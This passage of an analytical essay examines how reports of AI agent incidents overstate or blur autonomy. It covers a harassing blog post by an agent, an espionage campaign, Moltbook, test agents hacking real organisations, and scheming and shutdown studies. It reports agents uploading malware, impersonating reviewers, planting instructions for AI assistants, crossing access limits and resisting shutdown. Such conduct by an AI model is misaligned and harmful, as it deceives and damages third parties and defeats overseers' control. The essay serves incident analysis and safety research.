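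There are other reasons to be cautious about the operator's account. Nobody has verified who the operator is, and the operator has an obvious interest in appearing to have done little. The agent published its own copy of the file, which matches the operator's apart from several missing lines at the end, but the match proves little because the operator could post to the same blog. The operator also switched between models from several companies, and nobody can yet attribute the post to a particular model. The wording of the denial is also unclear. The clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" appears between "I did not instruct it to attack" and "I did not review the blog post", so the operator probably left out a "not". A paraphrase would have corrected the sentence without telling readers that its meaning was in question.

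Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters little, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That seems right for the person attacked. But autonomy matters a great deal to his other claim, repeated at the top of each follow-up post, that this was a first case of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild". If the operator ordered the post, a person was misusing a compliant tool. The same introduction also says without qualification that the agent wrote the piece "autonomously", although the text below it gives a one-in-four chance that it did not.

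### The espionage campaign

The word "autonomous" means something different in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently, and people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.

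The people directing Claude chose the targets, approved the move to active intrusion and the use of stolen passwords, and decided what data to take and keep. This is the first of the four cases, in which a person gives an agent a harmful goal. Claude was independent in how much of the work it did between approvals, not in wanting the outcome. A reader who sees "largely autonomous" in a headline could easily miss that distinction.

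The percentage is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says it is based on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but does not say exactly what it counted. Two worked examples in the report allow a rough estimate by time. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time was therefore between about 1% and 14%. Counting decisions instead would give people the larger share, because in both examples the consequential step went ahead only after a person had approved it.

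The total changes again if the count starts earlier. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the framework around Claude and that this was the hardest part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation involves 90 hours of work by the model and 10 by people, so the model's share is 90%. If people first spent 200 hours building the framework and used it only for this operation, the share falls to 30%. Both figures are correct, but readers can't tell which one a report is using unless it says where the count starts. Klein called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and thought it would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

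Even Anthropic had trouble paraphrasing its own report. Its web summary, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes 80–90% "of the campaign" to AI, whereas in the full report that figure refers to tactical work. The summary does include a useful estimate that the report lacks, of perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the summary's description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

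The two versions also disagree about the pretext. In the full report, the operators claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive testing. In the summary, they told Claude that it was itself such an employee. In both versions, they misled Claude about its task and hid the wider purpose. The harmful goal may therefore have looked harmless in Claude's input, which matters for judging whether the agent knew what it was doing. A few lines of the original prompts might show how convincing the pretext was, but Anthropic quotes none. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes asking Claude Code outright for a hacking program and getting a blunt refusal. That suggests the pretext made some difference, though one informal attempt can't show how much.

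Critics began complaining about missing evidence the day after publication, but they wanted different kinds of evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Such traces would help confirm that the attacks took place but would reveal almost nothing about who directed them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, asked more directly about autonomy. She praised the disclosure but noted that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene, and she asked for specifics, including prompts and failures. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who wondered why the models would give attackers 90% of what they want.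 The prompts would be the natural place to look for an answer to that question too.

Withholding some of this is defensible, since working prompts could help the next attacker. There is no such risk in disclosing the number of approvals, how many times a person sent Claude back to redo something, or the hours spent on the framework.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Within days, its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

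The barrier meant to keep humans out was weak. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that security researchers at the company Wiz traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that journalists found a way for people to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Fortune (2026) that some posts were written by people, some by AI, and some by AI on a topic that a person had chosen.

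Li tried to estimate from the timing of posts how many accounts were autonomous and how many were human-influenced. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at regular intervals and that a person's prompting would make the intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify.

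Li then looked for the first account to raise each of six themes that had gone viral. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Talk of consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency promotion all started with irregular accounts. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. It also proposed a discussion about "AI/agent life", so an agent that mused about its existence may have been following that suggestion, with no prompting from its owner.

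These findings are a good reason to doubt the early headlines, but they don't support Li's conclusion that the headlines were "almost certainly incorrect". An agent can wake every four hours and post only when it has something to add. If the gaps between its posts are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 40 hours, the coefficient is about 1.3, and Li's method labels the agent human-influenced even though nobody intervened. The method can just as easily label an agent autonomous when its owner has written "preach the crustacean gospel" into its personality file and left it to post on schedule for a month. At best, the method detects whether someone disturbed the schedule, which is only one of the ways people instruct an agent.

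Li had no accounts of known status to check the method against, and found no association between timing and promotional or task-like content. The main check was a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which every agent had to log in again. Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. But Li also writes that regular accounts surged in the days after the restart because they needed no manual work and "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged", which contradicts the first explanation. The case for attributing the manifestos against humanity to people is even weaker, because their first author fell in the unclear range. Li relies mainly on the manifestos becoming about seven times rarer after the restart, but all six themes declined.

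Asking owners gives more direct evidence of the instructions their agents received. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners of agents whose posts stood out. About 53% had supplied material of their own and 45% had given the agent a persona. Fifty of the 53 had changed the set-up at some point, and roughly two-thirds did so at least weekly. The sample is small and skewed towards distinctive agents, and the survey took place months after the viral posts, so the results can't be generalised to all of Moltbook. One agent they interviewed described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine", though the owner's configuration may also have shaped that answer. Lai and colleagues note that Moltbook does not record whether owners drafted or edited posts.

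Moltbook as a whole therefore doesn't fit into any single one of the four cases. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an owner can produce harmful posts simply by configuring an agent to spam or manipulate. Those posts would be a case of a person's harmful goal. A manifesto from an agent with a bland file and no messages from its owner might be something much stranger, but someone would have to publish the file and the message history to show that.

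Numbers about human influence also change as people repeat them. Shambaugh says Li's Tsinghua study estimated that 54% of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots". Li's figure was a share of the accounts with enough posts, not of activity, and it included agents whose owners had merely prompted them at odd hours. Shambaugh did add that he was unsure what the number meant.

### Measuring the human share

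A single percentage is a poor way to report human involvement. Counting words or keystrokes will nearly always make the agent look independent, because it produces text so easily. If MJ Rathbun's operator sent the usual five-word reply before the attack on Shambaugh, the operator wrote less than half a percent of the words in that exchange and the post combined, but that reply would have been the decision to let the agent answer unsupervised.

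It is better to list the decisions and name who made each one.

| Decision | Matplotlib post, by the operator's account | Espionage campaign | Viral Moltbook posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | The agent | The human operators | Unknown for most posts |
| Who set the goal | The operator: fix scientific software | The human operators | An owner, the site's suggestions or the agent |
| Who chose the method | The agent, with a file that urged it to push back | Claude, for most of the tactical work | Unknown |
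| Approvals before the harm | None | Perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign | Not recorded |
| Who could stop it | The operator, who let the agent run for six more days | The operators, and Anthropic, which banned the accounts | The owner or the site |

After the list, the writer should give the number of messages people sent during the run, the number of approvals the software requested, and how many of those requests people refused. Two hundred approvals without a refusal may mean that someone was approving without reading, whereas a person who refused a third of the requests was steering the agent. The writer should report separately the hours people spent on work before the run, such as building the scaffolding or writing the personality file. If the writer still wants to give a percentage, they should state what unit it is measured in and where the count starts.

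Reports can easily forget to cover when a person stopped the agent, because often nobody did. MJ Rathbun's operator heard about the criticism, sent one short correction and left the agent running. Leaving it running was a human decision about the agent's conduct, even though it required no typing.

In the matplotlib case, an operator had told an agent to fix scientific software and blog about the work, and the agent's personality file included an instruction not to stand down. After a volunteer rejected its code, the agent published an attack on the volunteer. The anonymous operator says they neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand.

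## Reporting tools, permissions, scaffolding and safeguards

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent he had built to connect to another computer on his network, then forgot about it. The agent connected, changed the system and left the computer unusable. Ezell and colleagues cite the case to show how much tools matter. Readers need more than the full prompt to understand the damage. They also need to know that the agent could run commands on the machine, that the scaffolding let it continue after connecting, and that nobody was watching.

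### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from accident investigation. Aviation investigators sort causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, supervision and the organisation. The version for AI agents has three kinds of cause.

System causes are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual causes are specific to one use and include how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could access. Cognitive errors, such as misreading an instruction, come immediately before the harm and usually have system or contextual causes.

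A single event can involve all three. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text on a web page, the scaffolding fails to filter it, and the agent treats it as an instruction. A company could respond by improving the filter, blocking the site or retraining the model.

Missing records often leave the cognitive part of an incident unexplained. When Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, they could establish from public advisories that the scaffolding had not caught the hidden command, but not whether Copilot mistook the command for a user's request or recognised it as hostile and complied anyway. Only the second explanation resembles a choice, but the leaked data would look the same in both cases.

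Their framework therefore matches each kind of record to the causes it can help identify.

| Record | System causes | Contextual causes | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts, and outside information the agent read | No | Yes | No |
| Logs from the parts of the scaffolding | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning, responses, actions and timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
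| System documentation, change logs and scaffolding code | Yes | No | No |
| Settings such as model version and random seed, and access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information: version, actions enabled, guides, access requirements, stored data, state and errors | No | Yes | No |

The settings and the access to the model are mainly useful for running the incident again.

The "No" entries are a little too strict, because a record that reveals one cause can also rule out another. For example, if the scaffolding's log shows that a coding agent never received the full error output, that is evidence of a system cause, and it also means the agent didn't ignore the errors.

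The framework has two larger gaps for anyone judging a claim of autonomy. It has no separate entry for safeguards and lists their outputs under scaffolding logs, so a writer could fill in every row without mentioning that someone had switched off the filters. It also gives little space to supervision and organisation, the upper levels of the aviation scheme, even though several of the best-known incidents of 2026 began with a misunderstanding between a company and its contractor.

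### What to disclose

The following list combines the tool items that Ezell and colleagues recommend with entries for scaffolding and safeguards.

| Item | What to state | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name and version | The exact tool, including extensions | A software fault that looks like a decision |
| Actions enabled | Whether the agent could only read, or also post, buy and delete | That no harmless tool would have done the job |
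| Credentials | Each account or key, and who supplied it | Whether the agent used what it had or obtained more |
| Network reach | What the agent could contact, what its operators believed it could contact, and what they told it | A mistake by the operators |
| Tool state | What the tool or site contained before and after the run | Material left by an earlier run |
| Retries and stopping | What the code does when the model fails or tries to give up | Persistence that came from the code |
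| Budget | Limits on time, text and money, and how much the agent used | How long it took before the harm occurred |
| Sub-agents | The number of models involved and what they sent each other | Which model made the decision |
| Filters and summaries | What the code removed or rewrote before the model received it | A rule that had dropped out of the input |
| Safeguards | On, off or absent, for each one, compared with ordinary use | That the public version would have blocked the act |
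| Monitoring | Who or what watched, and whether it could block actions or only record them | Why nobody stopped the agent |

Ezell and colleagues propose that the public report include the basic facts about a tool, and that developers keep the details of how the agent used it for investigators. This protects users' privacy, but it also leaves the source of the credentials out of the public report, and readers need that fact to judge a claim of autonomy. A company can usually state who supplied an account without revealing anything about its owner.

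The incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) show how much these items matter. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

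In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had reached the internet through "an open path". In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic (2026) adds that Mythos 5 got online with credentials it had found inside the exercise. Agents in this kind of exercise are invited to try any password they find, so using the credentials was not disobedience. But the detail is important because a reader of the July wording would probably assume the model was online from the start.

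Mythos 5 also created its own accounts. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, but the first email providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried to find money to pay for one, and eventually found an email provider that required neither a phone number nor payment. In the TaskRabbit test, by contrast, the researchers had supplied the login, the false name and the debit card. A report that mentioned only "a registered email address" would make the two agents look alike.

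### How scaffolding can look like persistence

An agent can keep going for a day only if the code around it keeps calling the model. Observers tend to describe such an agent as determined, and it may well have a tendency to persist. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in the runs that Anthropic analysed, no person sent a message between actions. The Mythos 5 run had reached 1,881 actions when the session timed out. Ezell and colleagues note that agents with more computing power can do better by trying a task repeatedly or reasoning for longer, so a larger computing budget also gives an agent more chances to find a harmful route.

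Scaffolding can keep an agent working when it is trying to stop. Anthropic's later assessment describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems "after being unable to abort its task". The summary does not explain what prevented the model from stopping. If the software had no command for giving up, a headline saying that the AI refused to stop hacking would be nearly the opposite of the truth.

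Twice during the Mythos 5 run, the scaffolding also replaced the conversation with a summary. Anthropic later paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility rose from almost none shortly before the second summary to about 40% just after it. Nothing in the outside world had changed at that moment, so the summary had probably altered the answers.

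A rule can also lose its effect while it is still in the input. Anthropic replayed the run from points just before harmful actions and inserted a message telling the model to deal only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it received, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came after the message, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without the message. These results suggest that one sentence at the top of the input would not be enough for a 30-hour run. In July, Anthropic had thought it likely that a prompt with a clear list of permitted systems would have kept Claude off the internet altogether, which may be true for the start of a run. An account of a broken rule should therefore include where the rule was in the input and whether the scaffolding repeated it.

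Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of Claude. In systems with several models, one model may plan, another may carry out the plan, and a third may check the result. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping a separate log for each model. Without these logs, a reader cannot tell whether the model that acted had received the user's instructions or only another model's version of them.

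### "Safeguards off" is too vague

A model can have several layers of protection, and people often remove only some of them. Training makes the model tend to refuse certain requests. Classifiers check inputs and outputs for signs of misuse, and monitors look for dangerous actions. Anthropic ran its exercises without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses for public models, but the models still had their safety training. Laboratories sometimes also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. A reader who knows only that "safeguards were off" can't tell which kind of model misbehaved, and the same act is much more surprising from a model with safety training.

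Accounts should also distinguish a safeguard that someone switched off from one that never existed in that setting. Whoever switched off a safeguard can explain that decision, but one that never existed may be missing just because nobody thought about it.

Companies often add that their public products would have blocked the behaviour. In July, Anthropic made this claim about its safeguards in general, and it later reported tests of specific ones. The cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Some new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they classified the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. The July claim was right about the cyber classifiers, but a reader could have taken it to cover every layer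 of protection. It also doesn't apply to internal use, where companies may run models without those classifiers.

### The AI Security Institute's hacking exercise

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI measures how well models can hack by running them on cyber ranges, simulated networks that contain a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs.

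AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do at their best. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines separated from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

In ten of the runs, agents took what AISI calls unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

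The most serious run lasted about 34 hours. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of it from the Institute's technical report. The agent searched GitHub, the site where programmers share code, for words related to its exercise. It found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the task and submitted a change containing malicious code. It then emailed the project's two maintainers under invented identities and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant.

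A GitHub user, whom SC Media identifies as Sinan Can Demir, 24, warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so the review would not look coordinated. It then used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification". A maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says some of the actions had limited real effects.

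AISI says nobody had told the agent to do any of this. The deception is the most striking part of the case, but several features of the set-up made it more likely.

The first is an error in the prompts. AISI writes that in "a number of runs" a misconfigured task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. A reader who signs as KC wrote, in a summary of the technical report posted as a comment on Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that some agents on the harder new range had received the instructions for the old one. Like the newsletter agent whose editor was away, an agent in that position had a task and knew of no honest way to finish it.

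The wrong prompts cannot explain all of this behaviour, because AISI found that in some runs agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed. Its blog post does not say how many of the ten runs had the correct prompt. The count matters because the configuration error would probably be the main cause if only one agent went after real targets with the correct prompt, but a minor factor if most of them did.

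The system prompt also encouraged the agent to keep trying. The technical report prints the prompt in an appendix, and Schneier praises the Institute for this, since OpenAI and Anthropic had not published theirs. KC quotes the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", which continues with advice to try different methods and tools. On the scale from ordering to forbidding, this is mild urging. It is ordinary advice for a difficult puzzle, much weaker than telling an agent to succeed at all costs, and it doesn't mention people. Still, an agent that believed it had no legitimate route left, and had been told to keep trying, was under more pressure than either would create alone.

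The instructions did not mention deception. AISI did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack) or to stay away from real targets. It explains that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The test is evidence against that assumption, though the assumption was understandable.

AISI explains in its post that it switched off the developers' classifiers for the exercise, but the sentence that Schneier and others quote could suggest that Mythos 5 still had them on. That sentence attributes 17 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol "with cyber classifiers (mechanisms to prevent misuse) disabled". Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that, according to the technical report, guardrails within Mythos 5 sometimes held it back from more extensive hacking.

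The runs may also have influenced one another, since 122 agents with access to the same website can leave things for each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Risky Bulletin thinks GPT-5.6 Sol probably came across these messages. If so, another agent supplied some of the means for Sol's two actions, and those actions are weaker evidence of what Sol would have done by itself. An account should therefore describe the state of a shared site before each run, even though testers usually think of runs as separate.

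AISI had no monitor watching this test as it ran. Its general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The behaviour began on 25 July, the alert came on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Ordinary visits to GitHub were unlikely to trigger an alert because AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet.

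### What remains of "unprompted"

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported the incident under the headline *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. Schneier wrote of AIs "going rogue" in his own headline. AISI's blog post uses the narrower phrase "without specific prompting". The word "specific" is important because the Institute had prompted the agents to hack something and encouraged them to keep trying, but had not prompted them to hack a real project or lie to the people who ran it.

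The Institute's own term, "unsanctioned", can also mislead, because it can mean either that nobody authorised an act or that somebody prohibited it. According to the published evidence, AISI had neither authorised the attacks nor expressly prohibited them.

Schneier, despite his headline, concludes from the prompt that the models found loopholes and broke no rules. This usefully corrects the idea that they rebelled, but it is less convincing as a description of everything the agent did. GitHub has confirmed that some of the activity violated its terms of service, and the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The agent may therefore have broken several of GitHub's rules without breaking any of the Institute's. Anyone who writes that an agent "stayed within the rules" should specify whose rules they mean.

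The same problem applies to permission. AISI had given the agents access to the whole internet so that they could download tools, but GitHub had not given anyone permission to submit malware. Writing only that "the agent had internet access" is accurate but leaves out what the agent was allowed to do there.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. But AISI, which runs such tests regularly, says it had never before seen a model aim social engineering at real people. Willison is right that AISI had removed two barriers, and AISI now accepts that it should have reconsidered the internet access sooner. That access explains how the agent could reach the maintainers, but not why it invented a second reviewer when someone caught it.

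The remaining claim is still serious. A person assigned the goal, but the agent chose to pursue it through deception, which nothing in the disclosed instructions suggested, and it continued after a member of the public objected. The case is closest to that of the website agent that deleted customer records, though here the set-up put more pressure on the agent. Everything the agent did served the exercise, so the case is not evidence that it had a goal of its own. AISI cannot yet say when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

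### Escaped, connected by mistake or given access

The day after AISI's disclosure, Meta confirmed a case of its own. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a source who said it had changed another company's internal systems. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the contractor that had also built Anthropic's exercises. OpenAI reported a similar incident with Irregular, in which its models had also been told they were offline.

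| | Anthropic | Meta | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Disclosed cause | A misunderstanding with Irregular | A misconfiguration by Irregular | AISI's own choice |
| What the testers told the agent | That it was in a simulation without internet access | Not in Meta's quoted statement | No ban on using the internet |
| Limits on targets | None stated in the prompts | Not in Meta's quoted statement | No specific ban on real targets or social engineering |
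| Safeguards | No classifiers or live monitoring, but safety training in place | Reduced, according to a US senator's letter | Developers' classifiers off, alignment training in place |
| Result | Agents entered real organisations' systems | The agent entered a company's systems | The most serious attempts failed |

Public descriptions blurred these causes almost at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment, although Anthropic had said that none of them deliberately tried to escape. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in her letter to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta's model "gained unauthorized internet access", which suggests the model got the access itself. Meta said a contractor had let it online. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox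 escape incidents* uses "escape" in its headline, although the article reports that Irregular had "unintentionally" provided the access.

One test of whether "escaped" is the right word is whether the agent would have been online if it had done nothing. An agent escapes only if it overcomes barriers that people built to contain it. An escape is evidence of ability, and often of a willingness to cross a boundary that the agent had reason to recognise. OpenAI's models escaped in July, when they used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test. The remedy is to strengthen containment and investigate why the model went through the barrier.

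If people connect an agent to the internet by mistake, its access is evidence about their conduct. They may also have told it something false, such as that it is in a sealed exercise. An agent that believes this has a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise, so its attack on that company is weaker evidence of bad intentions. Mythos 5 is a borderline case because it had to find credentials before it could get online, but no one had built a barrier to keep it offline once it used them.

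If testers deliberately give an agent internet access, the fact that it goes online is not evidence of its willingness to break out. We can learn more from what it does there, because it has not been misinformed about its connection. AISI's agents could still have thought that GitHub was part of the exercise, but they had not been misinformed about their access, as Anthropic's models had. AISI's case is therefore the stronger evidence of how agents treat strangers, even though no agent escaped and the worst attempts failed.

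The distinction also affects who has to act. Lowenstein, in a briefing for company lawyers, suggests treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as separate kinds of failure with different remedies and liabilities, rather than three degrees of severity. That seems right, because a better firewall would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but AISI meant to keep the connection open and so needed limits on what the agents could do with it.

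The explanation "connected by mistake" can also excuse an agent too much. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed. It withdrew that reading after a longer investigation, and now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic still found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal beyond its exercise.

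The company had run together two questions that need separate answers. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but it does not explain why they continued once there were signs that the systems were real. The three models that Anthropic studied in depth had all been told that they were offline, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach it and because the name matched the fictional target's.
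- Mythos 5 considered several times that it might be on the real internet, and each time reasoned its way back to a simulation.
- An internal research model attacked a real company, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run, however, the model usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Opus 4.7 in effect treated access as permission, and none of Anthropic's prompts listed the systems that the agents were allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The missing list therefore contributed to the harm, but it does not fully excuse the model, which almost never checked whether it had permission.

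Meta's August statement explains only how its model got online. Blunt Rochester called what followed "an autonomous attack", and Meta attributed it to a contractor's error. Both could be accurate, but without the prompt and a record of the run, outsiders cannot tell whether Muse Spark 1.1 mistook the other company for part of the exercise, as Opus 4.7 did, or ignored a clear list of permitted targets.

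## Testing how far the instructions explain the behaviour

AISI published the system prompt from its hacking exercise, which included advice not to give up. The prompt alone doesn't show whether that advice mattered, because the agents might have attacked strangers just as often without it. Finding out requires running the same agent many times with the advice and many times without it, keeping everything else the same. The runs without the advice are called the control condition.

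If a hypothetical agent lies in 60 of 100 runs with a particular sentence in its instructions and in 10 of 100 without it, the sentence accounts for about 50 of the 60 lies in that set-up. The other ten need another explanation. If the agent lies in 60 runs either way, the sentence doesn't explain the lying, however bad it looks. One run of each version would not be enough to tell, because a model can respond to the same input differently each time.

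### The case against the early experiments

Much of the early evidence on scheming lacked such comparisons, as Summerfield and colleagues pointed out in July 2025. They also criticised the reliance on anecdotes, the unclear theory and the conclusions that went further than the results.

Summerfield and colleagues' examples of anecdotal evidence include a study in which a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then lied to its manager. The study's researchers called the result an existence proof and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was. Summerfield and colleagues approve of these caveats, but observe that later papers still cite such results as stronger evidence than they are.

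A study needs the right control. In a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics and compared it with a version told to answer correctly. The first version did worse, as any model that follows instructions would. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted unexpected moves as hacks, although an unexpected move may just be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the claim of cheating for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

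The complaint about theory is that nobody had said what would count as scheming rather than confusion. A model told to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut down has conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the alarming part of the original result came from the shutdown story.

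In one experiment, a model wrote flattering comments about its company on request. When auditors later asked about unethical requests, the model didn't mention this one. The researchers called that spontaneous deception, which may be an overstatement, since the model might not have considered the request unethical.

### Two objections

One objection is that a single example is enough to show that a worst case is possible. If a model has blackmailed someone once, a company deciding whether to give it access to everyone's email may not care about the exact rate. Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls can show which.

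The objection is right about what can happen, and sometimes knowing that is enough to make a decision. But people who want to act on a worst case still need a control. If a company sees one blackmail attempt and bans prompts that press the model, its effort is wasted if the model also blackmails without them.

The other objection is that scheming can be part of following an instruction. Summerfield and colleagues reply that it should then have a different name. This works well when one person gives all the instructions, but less well when an agent deceives one person in order to obey another. Suppose a customer orders an agent to reach a goal at all costs, and the agent secretly disables a monitor that its developer installed. From the developer's side, that is covert pursuit of an unwanted goal, whoever wrote the order. An experiment can establish whether the agent still disables the monitor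 when the customer drops the order, and this matters more than what the behaviour is called.

Summerfield and colleagues concede that running every possible control could delay a study until it has lost much of its impact, since AI capabilities jump every few months. But they reject the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of proof, because judging evidence by how much its conclusion matters invites confirmation bias.

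### Goal wording and shutdown instructions, 2024 and 2025

Apollo Research's tests of in-context scheming, published in December 2024, are the best-known early example. Apollo gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then found information suggesting that its developers had a different goal, and that it could still pursue the one Apollo had given it by, for example, disabling an oversight mechanism. Five models, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, schemed in at least some of the tests.

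Apollo also ran versions that kept the goal but dropped the strong wording, and reported only rare instances of scheming. That suggests the strong wording caused most of the behaviour. It did not cause all of it, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes underperformed on purpose even when Apollo gave it no goal. The weaker prompts still placed the model in a story with a conflict and a way to win it, so the rare cases aren't evidence of what those models would have done in an office.

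To test how models respond to being shut down, Palisade Research gave them a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. In the result that made headlines in May 2025, o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs, even though Palisade had told it to allow itself to be shut down.

Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test that summer with clearer instructions. They concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that the model saw finishing the problems as its main job. When they added to the instructions that complying with a shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini.

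This is good evidence that those models were not determined to survive whatever anyone told them, but weaker evidence that they had merely been confused. A sentence that puts shutdown first clarifies the instructions, but it is also a direct order, which would stop an obedient model even if it had some inclination to keep running. A version of the dessert test would separate the two explanations better. If a model overrides an instruction to pause someone else's program as often as it overrides its own shutdown, self-preservation does not explain the behaviour.

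Palisade later tested more models and wordings, and found that some models still sabotaged the shutdown when explicitly told not to interfere. The models it tested were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. DeepMind's explanation may be right for the models DeepMind tested but not for all models.

### Blackmail in 16 models

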